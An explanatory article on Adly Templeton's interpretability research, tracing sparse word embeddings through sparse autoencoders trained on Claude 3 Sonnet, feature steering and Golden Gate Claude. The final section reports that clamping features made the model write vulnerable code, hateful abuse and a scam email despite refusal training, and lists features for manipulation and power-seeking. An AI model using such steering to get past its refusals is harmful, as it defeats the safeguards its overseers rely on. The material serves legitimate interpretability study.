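# Adly Templeton and the Scaling of Sparse Autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet

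## Templeton's work before Claude 3 Sonnet

Adly Templeton is an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a neural network represent. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) split the internal activity of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model, into millions of parts. Many of them matched concepts a person could name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or insincere praise, and turning a part up or down changed what the model wrote. Anthropic's previous paper on the method had used a tiny single-layer model, and nobody knew whether anything similar would work on a model with real users. Templeton and Tom Conerly share first authorship of the paper, which has 26 authors.

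Templeton had worked on related problems for some years before the Claude 3 Sonnet research. While at Williams College in Massachusetts, Templeton worked with the computer scientist Jugal Kalita to look for meaning in single dimensions of sentence vectors. In *Exploring Sentence Vector Spaces through Automatic Summarization* (2018), they found 29 dimensions of one kind of vector that correlated with how well a sentence served in a summary. Templeton's 2020 honours thesis and 2021 workshop paper were about making word vectors readable. By May 2023 Templeton was co-writing research notes at Anthropic, and was still among the team's authors in 2025, in *Circuits Updates* (2025) and in Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

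### Features, superposition and dictionary learning

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a long list of numbers, and each layer of the network computes something from that list and adds the result to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and they call the numbers a network computes at each layer its activations. The list as a whole shapes what the model writes next, but its individual entries mean very little to a person.

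Word embeddings, an older and simpler technology, have the same trouble. An embedding is a fixed list of numbers for each word, and words with similar uses get similar lists. If one treats each list as an arrow in a space of 300 dimensions, the arrows add up in sensible ways. Templeton (2021), in *Word Equations*, gives an equation for *heroine* that begins, once one leaves out the grammatical terms,

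$$\text{heroine} \approx 0.66\,\text{hero} + 0.35\,\text{protagonist} + 0.14\,\text{actress} + 0.13\,\text{girl} + \dots$$

The concept *hero* is represented by a direction rather than by any single one of the 300 numbers, and a direction generally involves many of those numbers at once. A direction that represents a concept is called a feature. Dictionary learning is the search for a set of directions, called the dictionary, such that every vector in a large collection can be written as a weighted sum of only a few of them.

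A space of 300 dimensions has room for at most 300 directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. According to the superposition hypothesis, neural networks exploit this to represent more features than they have dimensions. This causes interference, because reading one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature. The noise stays tolerable if most features are inactive most of the time, which seems likely for something like Hebrew script.

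Superposition would also explain why neurons, the single entries in a layer's activations, are poor units of study. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, while a unit that responds to only one concept is called monosemantic. Undoing superposition means recovering thousands of feature values from a few hundred neuron values, a problem that ordinarily has no unique solution. Sparsity makes it possible because few of the infinitely many combinations that fit use only a handful of features.

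### *Word Equations*

Templeton described a method for rewriting word embeddings as sparse sums in a 2020 preprint, *Inherently Interpretable Sparse Word Embeddings through Sparse Coding*, and in a Williams honours thesis of the same title, then published it in 2021 at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing neural networks for language. Other researchers had already rewritten embeddings this way. In 2015, Manaal Faruqui and colleagues used a dictionary learned by an optimiser, so a person had to inspect each dimension afterwards and guess its meaning. Templeton built the dictionary from word embeddings, so every dimension has a name from the start.

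The input is a set of pretrained FastText embeddings, 300 numbers each, for the 30,000 most frequent English words. Templeton first defines eleven grammatical directions. The noun direction is the average of all noun vectors, and the plural direction is the average difference between singular and plural over about fifty hand-collected pairs. In early experiments without these directions, grammatical information spread across the dictionary, so each word's direction encoded some tense or number as well as meaning. To prevent this, Templeton makes the eleven directions perpendicular to one another and subtracts their components from every other dictionary entry.

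Ordinary words fill the remaining 2,989 places. A filter keeps about 11,000 common lower-case nouns, verbs and adjectives. An algorithm then picks from these one at a time, favouring words that resemble much of the vocabulary but differ from those it has already picked. The first four words it picked were *beautiful*, *young*, *murdering* and *government*.

To encode a word, Templeton reads off the eleven grammatical coefficients by projection and subtracts that part. For the remainder $v_D$, the method solves

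$$\min_{v_S}\ \|v_D - v_S B\|_2^2 + \alpha \|v_S\|_1,$$

where $B$ is the dictionary and $v_S$ the list of coefficients to find. The left-hand term penalises a poor reconstruction. The right-hand term penalises the total size of the coefficients and so pushes most of them to zero, with $\alpha$ setting how hard it pushes. At $\alpha = 0.35$ the average word keeps 20 nonzero coefficients out of 3,000. The equation for *carbon*, which Templeton drew at random, has exactly that many: eleven grammatical ones and these nine words.

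$$\begin{aligned}\text{carbon} \approx\ & 0.79\,\text{nitrogen} + 0.30\,\text{fossil} + 0.13\,\text{wood} + 0.11\,\text{global} + 0.10\,\text{atoms} \\ & + 0.092\,\text{aluminum} + 0.073\,\text{greenhouse} + 0.046\,\text{forestry} + 0.017\,\text{sink} + \dots\end{aligned}$$

The equation includes the element, the fuel and the climate problem. Other equations are less tidy. *Tornado* is mostly *hurricane* and *typhoon*, but it also has a weight of 0.23 on *tractor* and a small negative weight on *opium*.

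Templeton compared the vectors with the original FastText vectors and Faruqui's on three tasks: completing analogies (man is to woman as king is to what?), sorting film reviews into positive and negative ones, and sorting questions by the kind of answer they call for. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Vectors | Average nonzero entries | Analogies | Film reviews (IMDB) | Questions (TREC) |
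|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastText | 300 | 88 | 85.35 | 84.2 |
| Faruqui and colleagues | 136 | 65 | 85.54 | 84.4 |
| Templeton, α = 0.1 | 127 | 50 | 87.51 | 86.2 |
| Templeton, α = 0.35 | 20 | 20 | 86.46 | 84.0 |

The sparse vectors do much worse on analogies. Templeton attributes this to the task requiring an exact match, so that slight noise in the vectors produces a wrong answer. The gain on film reviews is more surprising, since the sparse vectors have lost information. When Templeton converted the α = 0.1 vectors back to 300 dimensions, accuracy on reviews dropped to 85.08, below that of the original vectors. The gain must therefore come from how the sparse vectors arrange the information, presumably because a simple linear classifier can draw more distinctions with 3,000 inputs than with 300. But Faruqui's vectors also had 3,000 dimensions and barely improved on FastText, so the number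 of dimensions can't fully explain the gain.

Templeton ran a word intrusion test with human annotators on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Each annotator saw five words, four that ranked highest on a dimension and one from its bottom half, and had to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.20. Accuracy was 0.31 for FastText, 0.77 for Faruqui's vectors and 0.80 for Templeton's, with just over 820 judgements for each. It rose to 0.84 when annotators also saw the dimension's name as a hint. Only the increase from 0.80 to 0.84 tests Templeton's idea, and it is statistically significant (p = .040) but small. Most of the improvement over FastText comes from sparsity, which Faruqui's learned dictionary also had.

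A dimension's built-in name can also be misleading. In the film-review classifier, nearly all the heaviest dimensions make immediate sense (*dreadful* and *horrible* count against a film, *fabulous* counts for it), but *shall* ranks 24th, as a sign of a good review. The words that score highest on that dimension are *henceforth*, *herein*, *hereafter*, *thereof* and *hereby*. Templeton had to look at these words, as one would with an unnamed dimension, to learn that it tracks a formal, slightly archaic tone. Templeton also listed unsolved problems: similar words can receive very different sparse codes, and there was no framework for what it means for an embedding to be interpretable.

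### *Towards Monosemanticity*

At Anthropic, the team used dictionary learning to decompose a language model's activation vectors, but did not at first know whether it told them anything true. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), Templeton and six colleagues wrote that sparse decompositions suggested simple hypotheses, but that they couldn't rule out having merely found a convenient lens that showed some features and hid others. They hoped for an objective test based on how much information a description took. On synthetic data with a known number of features, the description that took the least information used exactly that number. By October, the team had found that on real activations this measure generally failed to track whether people could make sense of the features.

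Templeton was one of five core contributors to "Towards Monosemanticity", published in October 2023, alongside Trenton Bricken, Joshua Batson, Brian Chen and Adam Jermyn. The team chose about the simplest language model that they could not already explain, a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) with one layer. Its MLP, the part of the layer that transforms each token's numbers separately, had 512 neurons. The team trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion activations from the MLP. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small two-layer network that learns to rebuild an activation from a few features in a large learned set, called a dictionary. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and most of the analysis used one with 4,096.

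The team tried several classic methods that solve an optimisation problem for each vector, as *Word Equations* did for 30,000 words. They preferred the SAE because it can handle billions of examples. They also worried that a strong solver might find features that the language model itself could not access. An SAE does little more arithmetic than one of the model's own layers, so the model can plausibly use the features an SAE recovers.

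One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. The neuron that most closely matches the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, with Arabic only a small part, so studying individual neurons would not have revealed the feature.

The team picked that example for its clarity, so they also compared typical features with typical neurons. Jermyn scored a random sample of 162 features and neurons for interpretability, on a scale up to 14, without knowing which were which. Each was judged across its whole range of activity, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning if one reads only the text that activates them most. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that Jermyn couldn't form even a hypothesis.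 The sample was small and the judge was an author, but an automated check also favored features, though by a much narrower margin. Claude wrote an explanation of each unit and then used it to guess which tokens the unit would make more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where chance is 50%.

According to the paper's contributions statement, Bricken first implemented SAEs for the project and argued for using them. Templeton and Bricken then did the research to make them work, testing training settings and establishing how much the quantity of data mattered. The other authors remark on how hard it is to convey the amount of labour this took. The two also introduced neuron resampling, which addresses features that stop activating during training and so waste capacity. At four points in training, the procedure finds the inactive features, picks inputs that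 the SAE currently reconstructs badly, and points each inactive feature at one of them.

Templeton also worked with Bricken and Conerly on the engineering needed to handle large numbers of tokens, and built the tools for deleting a feature and measuring how much the model's predictions worsened. Templeton also worked on a control that used copies of the language model with shuffled weights. If SAEs had found equally good features in these copies, the features would have reflected only patterns in text, not what the model had learned. In the shuffled model, SAEs found mostly single-token features and features that the team could not interpret. Tom Henighan led the project, and Chris Olah, Batson and Jermyn drafted most of the text.

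Templeton's method in *Word Equations* uses a fixed dictionary of known words and only has to find the coefficients, whereas an SAE learns the dictionary too. The SAE's features have serial numbers instead of names (the Arabic one is A/1/3450), so a person or another language model must study the text that activates each one and propose a label. But the SAE also finds features that nobody would have thought to list. The 512-feature dictionary has one feature for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. The 4,096-feature dictionary has three: one for letters, one for digits, and one for base64 that decodes to ordinary text, a distinction that surprised the researchers. No evidence shows that one method led to the other. Bricken and colleagues name Faruqui and several others in their review of earlier dictionary learning on word embeddings, but not Templeton.

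### The question of scale

A one-layer transformer is a very weak language model, so Bricken and colleagues named work on larger models as one of the most important next steps. They were hopeful, partly because another group had found interpretable features in a six-layer model. The obvious obstacle was cost, and they thought it plausible that the SAE would cost more to train than the model under study. For a single layer of 10,000 neurons, a dictionary with 100 features per neuron needs an SAE of about 20 billion parameters. Many features would also be so rare that the SAE might have to train on a substantial share of the model's own training text.

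Silent, or "dead", features also became a bigger problem as SAEs grew. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for January 2024, Jermyn and Templeton reported that more than half the features in very large SAEs could be dead even with resampling. They proposed replacing resampling with "ghost grads", which gives dead features an extra training signal towards whatever the SAE is failing to reconstruct. In the February update, Conerly wrote that ghost grads helped greatly on one-layer models but made little difference in early tests on larger ones.

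The January notes describe work by Jermyn, Conerly, Bricken and Templeton on an SAE for an eight-layer transformer. Features in the last layer resembled those of the one-layer model, often responding to a single token and predicting a likely next one. Layers four to six seemed to hold the most abstract features, including ones for violence, conflict between people and body language that shows emotion. The researchers had looked for features relevant to safety, so these examples are not a random sample, and they reported only moderate confidence in their labels.

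In the same notes, Templeton was first author of a short item on models with billions of parameters. Many of the features in these models were multilingual, and one responded to the idea of uniqueness in many languages. The team asked readers to treat everything in the notes like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

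## Training sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet and testing the features

Anthropic released Claude 3 Sonnet on March 4, 2024. Templeton and colleagues studied the version customers were using, which had been trained as a chat assistant, but did not disclose its size. They trained SAEs on the residual stream at the model's middle layer. The residual stream is narrower than the MLP layers, so training SAEs on it takes less compute, and the team expected to find abstract features about halfway through the model. Because the stream is a running sum of earlier layers' outputs, using it also partly avoids the problem of features that span several layers (cross-layer superposition). The SAEs' training data resembled Sonnet's pretraining text but contained no images or chat-format conversations.

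### How the autoencoder works

The team first multiplies all the activations by a single constant, so that their average squared length equals the number of dimensions in the residual stream. This lets the same training settings carry over between models of different sizes. An encoder then computes a strength $f_i$ for each feature, and a decoder rebuilds the activation $\mathbf{x}$ from those strengths:

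$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is active only if $\mathbf{x}$ points far enough along the encoder direction $\mathbf{e}_i$ to overcome the bias $b_i$. The decoder scales one arrow $\mathbf{d}_i$ for each active feature and adds them up, together with a constant $\mathbf{c}$. Training adjusts all of these numbers to lower the average of

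$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2.$$

The two terms balance accuracy against sparsity, as they did in *Word Equations*, but the penalty now includes the arrow's length, $\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2$. Without it, training could repeatedly halve every strength and double every arrow, which would halve the penalty each time without changing the reconstruction. In the one-layer study, the team prevented this by fixing every arrow's length at one. Now they let the length vary and included it in the penalty. Anthropic's April 2024 notes called this the most important change to the method since that study. Bricken proposed it, and Conerly and Templeton confirmed that it helped.

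Training favours a dictionary with one feature that points along an activation over a dictionary that has to combine several features to rebuild it, provided that activations like it are common enough to be worth a feature. For example, suppose the activation is (3, 4), which has length 5, with $\lambda = 1$ and the constants set to zero. One dictionary has a feature with the unit arrow (0.6, 0.8), which points in the same direction as the activation. At strength $a$ the loss is $(5-a)^2 + a$, which is lowest at $a = 4.5$, where it equals 4.75. A second dictionary has only two features, one along each axis. Their best strengths are 2.5 and 3.5, and the loss is 6.5. Either dictionary could rebuild the activation perfectly, but the penalty adds up the lengths of the arrows used, which would total 5 for the first dictionary and 7 for the second.

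Training in this example also underestimates the strength of each feature. The diagonal feature should have a strength of 5 but gets 4.5. Each axis feature is also half a unit too low, and a feature with a true strength below 0.5 would get a strength of zero. This is called "shrinkage", and Templeton and colleagues believed that it significantly harmed their SAEs at any size. They tried a penalty based on the tanh function, which levels off, so it penalizes a strong activation little more than a moderate one. It improved their numerical measures but made the features harder to interpret, and they didn't know why. By January 2025, Anthropic had adopted a recipe, co-written by Templeton, that combined a tanh penalty with JumpReLU. JumpReLU replaces ReLU and sets everything below a learned threshold to zero, leaving larger values unchanged.

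### The three runs

The team trained three SAEs, called 1M, 4M and 34M. They counted a feature as dead if it never activated in a sample of ten million tokens.

| SAE | Features | Dead | Live features, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

In all three autoencoders, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. A few hundred features out of 34 million is extremely sparse, though Burget (2024), in *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, pointed out that the usual rule of thumb had been 20 to 100 active features.

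The dead features were a setback, because a month earlier the team had reported that under 1% of features died with its new recipe and had dropped resampling and ghost grads as unnecessary. The 34M SAE has eight times as many features as the 4M one but only a little over four times as many live ones. The January 2025 recipe addressed this by adding a small penalty on features that fail to activate, which the team found "extremely helpful", and by using starting values that make every feature active on some of the data.

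To decide how long to train an SAE of a given size, the team used scaling laws, which are trends fitted to small runs and extended to large ones. The compute needed to train an SAE grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, so with a fixed amount of compute, training more features means training for fewer steps. Lindsey, Conerly and Henighan tried many combinations and noted which gave the lowest loss for each amount of compute. As compute increased, the lowest loss fell roughly as a power law. The best numbers of features and steps both rose as power laws, with features rising somewhat faster. The team used these trends to choose the number of steps for the 34M run, and a similar trend to narrow down the learning rate (how far each step changes the SAE).

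These laws predict the loss, which is only a proxy for the interpretable features the team wanted. Low-loss dictionaries tended to have such features, but the team had no independent standard for how much reconstruction accuracy to trade for sparsity, and it had little confidence that its choice was the best one.

### Templeton's part in the engineering

According to the paper's contributions statement, Templeton's work was mostly engineering. Templeton implemented tensor parallelism, which splits an SAE across several accelerators. The 34M SAE needs an encoder vector and a decoder vector for each feature, and each vector has as many dimensions as the residual stream. Anthropic has not published that number, but at a hypothetical 4,000 dimensions the SAE would have about 270 billion parameters, far too many for one accelerator.

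Templeton and Conerly also scaled up the collection of activations from Sonnet, sped up data loading during training, and built automatic plots of each run's progress. They took primary responsibility for test failures and fixed bugs in the machine-learning code. Templeton, Conerly and Jonathan Marcus scaled the feature visualisations to millions of features, so that researchers could look up the text that activates each one. Templeton, Conerly and Henighan drew up the first design for software that managed interdependent jobs on the computing cluster.

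The team shuffled the training data because activations come out of the model in the order of the text, and an SAE trained on them in that order could pick up patterns from the ordering. Strad, a blogger who summarised a recorded discussion among Anthropic's interpretability researchers, reports that the data reached petabytes and that shuffling increasingly slowed experiments until the team stopped to redesign it. Marcus built the new shuffle with help from Conerly.

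The training recipe came from a long series of experiments, mainly by Conerly, Templeton, Bricken and Marcus. Templeton was first author of a list of improvements in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the team's online journal, and of the March 2024 follow-up in the same journal. The team has since changed its mind about two of the improvements, according to a notice now at the top of the list.

Templeton supported Nick Turner's analysis of how specific the features are, but the statement does not list Templeton as a writer of any section. Olah wrote the introduction and discussion, which contain the paper's more general claims about features and safety.

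### Do the features match their labels?

Feature 34M/31164353 is labeled the Golden Gate Bridge because of the text that activates it most. The team measured how often a feature's concept is present when the feature is active, which they call specificity. They chose four features with simple meanings: the bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure. For each feature, Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's largest model at the time, scored how well the feature's description matched about 1,000 pieces of text that activated it. A 0 meant that the description was irrelevant to the text, and a 3 meant that it cleanly identified the text that activated the feature.

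Strong activations all matched the features' descriptions well, but weak ones were much less specific. The bridge feature activates weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. The transport feature, which responds to trains, tunnels and even wormholes, also activates weakly on instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts.

Burget judged from the charts that one could trust a feature only above an activation level of roughly 0.3 to 0.4, and noted that few activations are that strong. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects more sharply that the bridge feature is irrelevant to the bridge most of the time it is active, so its name gives a false sense of security. Templeton and colleagues were less worried, because the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most. They had also found that rounding weak activations down to zero could improve specificity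 without adding much reconstruction error. This is a fair defence of using features to control the model, but it helps less with using them as detectors, which would each first need a sensible threshold.

The team tested some subtler features on new examples written for the purpose. One feature is active on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme code, but not on the same typo in an English sentence. It is also active on division by zero and on invalid inputs, so it seems to represent errors in code generally. Another feature is active on functions that add numbers. When the researchers defined a function `bar` that only called a second function, the feature was active if the second function added its inputs and inactive if it multiplied them, so the feature does more than match words or symbols. The bridge feature is also active on photographs of the bridge, although the SAE's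 training data included no images.

The team largely did not measure sensitivity, which is how reliably a feature is active when its concept is present. Measuring it is difficult because an unbiased sample of text about a concept is hard to collect, and a feature may represent something narrower than its label. As a basic check, they gave the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek. The bridge feature was the most active of all features in every language tested. This is good evidence of sensitivity for one very clear feature, but not for others. Burget noticed that a feature labelled "Rwanda" did not seem to be active on the word "Rwanda" at all in the paper's examples, and that the Margaret Thatcher feature responded inconsistently to her name.

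### Features and neurons

The residual stream receives the output of every earlier MLP layer, so an SAE feature might just copy one neuron from one of those layers. The SAE would then use a lot of computation to find something that was already there. Lindsey took a random sample of features from the 1M SAE and measured each one's correlation with every neuron in all the earlier layers. For 82% of the features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. The researchers inspected some of these best matches by hand and found that the neuron's meaning had almost nothing in common with the feature's.

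The team also compared how easy features and neurons are to interpret. Claude 3 Opus wrote explanations for 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then used each explanation to predict activations on new text. The predictions were significantly better for features. Features also scored higher for specificity, and when the team checked 50 of each by hand, the neurons typically responded to several unrelated things.

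Several groups have since made a case for neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as SAE features do. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers can study neurons directly. Cammarata had helped establish the older view by finding, with Olah, an early example of apparent superposition in an image model, but now thinks they misread it.

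In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main function, and about 7% have two related ones. He attributes much of the remaining mess to neurons' meanings broadening during training. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself". The 90% figure depends on how much weight one gives to weak activations, such as those of a *Titanic* neuron on other voyages and on steam engines. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is also weakly active on related things, so it would be inconsistent to count this against neurons but not features.

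*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model adds "John" both on a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the Gospel of John. It looks polysemantic if judged only by its inputs. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled.

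These results weaken the inference that neurons are unreadable, which the 2024 comparison seemed to support. They don't contradict the comparison itself, which judged neurons by their inputs and used a different model and the tools available in 2024. They also don't affect the 82% figure, since a model can have both readable neurons and readable directions that don't match any neuron. Outsiders can't rerun the comparison with newer methods because Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary.

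Even if neurons are readable, a model might use too many of them to study conveniently. Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) reported in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons are sparse as well as easy to describe. A pseudonymous reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token for their predictions to stay almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

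### Splitting and missing features

Features with similar meanings tend to point in similar directions. Features for Alcatraz and the Presidio are near the Golden Gate Bridge feature, and those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further away. The three SAEs share one activation space, so the team could also compare features across them. The 1M SAE has one "San Francisco" feature in this region, the 4M SAE has two, and the 34M SAE has eleven more specific ones. The team calls this feature splitting. Larger SAEs also have features for concepts that are missing from smaller ones. For example, the 4M and 34M SAEs have a group of earthquake features with no nearby counterpart in the 1M SAE.

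Feature splitting makes it hard to say how many features Sonnet has, because the count depends partly on the size of the dictionary. It is easier to test whether a given concept has its own feature. Hoagy Cunningham gave the model a phrase naming the concept, took the five most active features, had Claude 3 Sonnet explain them, and had a person judge whether any explanation singled out the concept. Sonnet can list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, yet only about 60% of the boroughs had a feature in the 34M SAE. The model may still represent the others by combining features. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York State" would together identify New York City.

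Whether a concept gets its own feature depends closely on how often it appears in the training text. The team checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. In each SAE, a concept had an even chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. For the 34M SAE, which had about 12 million live features, that frequency was slightly less than once per 12 million tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features.

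This means that learning features for rare concepts takes a lot of computing. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn a concept, the amount of training data must grow in proportion to the number of features. The computing needed per token also grows with the number of features, so the total grows with roughly the square of that number. Features for concepts ten times rarer would take about a hundred times as much computing. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, and that finding them all at every layer would take far more computing than training Sonnet had.

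SAE researchers have since moved to much larger models. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes an SAE for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters. Goodfire did not say how many features the SAE has. The company collected 3 billion activations from one layer overnight, about 33 terabytes after compression, which is fewer than the 8 billion activations Anthropic used for its one-layer model in 2023. A concept that occurs once per billion tokens would appear about three times in 3 billion tokens.

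## Steering the model and the safety-relevant features

A feature could track the Golden Gate Bridge perfectly and still have no effect on what Sonnet writes. To test whether features affect the output, Templeton and colleagues fixed individual features at chosen values while the model ran, which they call "clamping", and then read what it wrote. They call this method feature steering.

### How clamping works

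At the middle layer, the SAE turns the activation $\mathbf{x}$ into a reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ that misses by some error $\mathbf{e}$, so $\mathbf{x} = \hat{\mathbf{x}} + \mathbf{e}$. The team replaced one feature's strength $f_i$ with a chosen value $\alpha$, rebuilt the reconstruction, and added the same error back. The decoder only adds up arrows, so the other features' contributions stay as they were, and the result is

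$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{x} + (\alpha - f_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i,$$

where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the feature's direction, scaled to length one. The later layers then run on $\mathbf{x}_{\text{new}}$. The team repeated this at every token, in the user's question as well as in the reply.

For example, suppose the activation is (2, 1) and the SAE reconstructs it as (1.8, 1.1), leaving an error of (0.2, −0.1). The feature points along (0.6, 0.8) and has a strength of 0.5. Clamping its strength at 10 adds 9.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5.7, 7.6), which moves the reconstruction to (7.5, 8.7). With the error added back, the later layers receive (7.7, 8.6), which is the original activation plus (5.7, 7.6). Because the SAE's reconstruction is incomplete, leaving out the error would change the model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to the feature.

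Clamping adds the full $\alpha\,\mathbf{d}_i$ if the feature is inactive and only the difference if it is already active. Clamping a feature to a negative value, which the encoder never produces, pushes the activation in the opposite direction.

The team measured clamped values in multiples of the feature's maximum activation over the SAE's training data, and mostly tried values from −10 to 10. Interesting results usually required values outside the feature's natural range. The researchers suspected this was because they changed only one feature at a time. Text about the bridge would normally also activate features for the word "bridge" and for famous landmarks, so one feature alone has to be stronger to have the same effect. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically broke down and might repeat one token forever, presumably because the added term is so large that it overwhelms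 the other information the later layers need.

Some of the most convincing tests used the two code features from the previous section. When the team clamped the code-error feature at 3 times its maximum, Sonnet responded to a correct Python function with an error message for a nonexistent bug. At −5 times, it ignored a misspelt variable and gave the output that the corrected code would have produced. With a slightly different prompt, it rewrote the function without the typo, although this depended on the prompt's exact wording. When the team clamped the addition feature at 5 times its maximum, Sonnet read a function that multiplies 1 by 2, answered 3, and explained that the function returns a sum.

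The researchers labelled these features from the text that activates them, then clamped them where they were inactive. The method did not guarantee that the effects would match the labels, so the match is good evidence that the model uses these features roughly as the labels suggest.

### Golden Gate Claude

According to Anthropic, when asked about its physical form, Sonnet normally responded that it had none. With the Golden Gate Bridge feature set to 10 times its maximum activation, it responded, "my physical form is the iconic bridge itself".

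The paper came out on May 21, 2024. Two days later, according to *Timeline of Claude*, Anthropic let the public try a version of Sonnet with this feature turned up. Visitors to the Claude website could open "Golden Gate Claude" for 24 hours by clicking a bridge logo. In Anthropic's examples, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll when asked how to spend $10, and it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day when asked for a love story. The programmer Willison (2024), in *Golden Gate Claude*, asked it to name a pet pelican, and its first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

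A developer could get something similar by telling the model to pretend to be a bridge, but that adds text to the model's input. Fine-tuning trains the model on further examples and changes its weights. Steering changes only the activations as they pass through the middle layer. Anthropic called it a "precise, surgical change". The description fits the edit, which adds a known vector at a known layer, but not the effect, because the bridge came up in answers to almost any question.

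### Searching for safety-relevant features

The team was especially interested in features plausibly connected to ways a model could cause harm, such as deception or sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Nobody could look through all of the millions of features. The simplest way to search was to write a prompt about a concept and list the features most active on it. But such a list mixes features for the concept with features for its wording. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active features included one for the word "bridge" in several languages and one for landmarks such as Machu Picchu.

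Sets of prompts worked better than single prompts for finding the features related to a concept. The researchers kept only the features that were active on every prompt about the concept, and often discarded those that were also active on contrasting prompts. Sometimes they had Claude write the prompts, such as examples of AIs pretending to be good. For unsafe code, they trained a simple classifier on the features' activity over secure and vulnerable programs and looked at which features it relied on.

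They also searched by effect on the output, using a measure called attribution. Let $\Delta$ be the model's score for one possible next token minus its score for another. A feature's attribution is

$$f_i\,(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{x}} \Delta),$$

which estimates how much $\Delta$ would fall if one turned the feature off. The team tried this on a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, comparing "Sacramento" with "Albany". The top five features were for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers, although the Lakers feature was only the 70th most active. The team then turned off each active feature in turn to measure its true effect. Of the ten features with the highest attribution, eight were among the ten with the largest true effect, compared with three of the ten most active features. The authors call this example somewhat cherry-picked,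 and on some other prompts attribution found nothing so revealing.

The contributions statement credits eight people with finding the safety-relevant features: Joshua Batson, Esin Durmus, Daniel Freeman, Tristan Hume, Jack Lindsey, Monte MacDiarmid, Francesco Mosconi and Alex Tamkin. Lindsey led the steering experiments, and Tamkin and MacDiarmid contributed examples. Templeton is not on the list, though these searches depended on the SAEs and feature visualisations Templeton helped build.

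One of several families of features concerns unsafe code. Setting a feature for security vulnerabilities to 5 times its maximum activation led Sonnet to write a short C program that reserved one byte too few for a piece of text and never released the memory. A feature for backdoors (hidden ways into a system) is also active on photographs of hidden cameras.

Another family of features concerns bias. A feature for discussions of gender bias in professions changed how the model completed a sentence that began "I asked the nurse a question, and". By default the model alternated between "she" and "he". With the feature set to 5 times its maximum, it used only female pronouns and added that nursing had historically been female-dominated. A feature for hatred and slurs, set to 20 times its maximum, made the model alternate between racist abuse and condemnation of itself, which the authors found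 unnerving.

The team also found features for flattery, manipulation, seizing power, and biding one's time while hiding one's strength, as well as features for dangerous and criminal subjects. When they turned up a feature for scam emails, Sonnet wrote one despite being trained to refuse.

### Flattery, secrecy and a forgotten word

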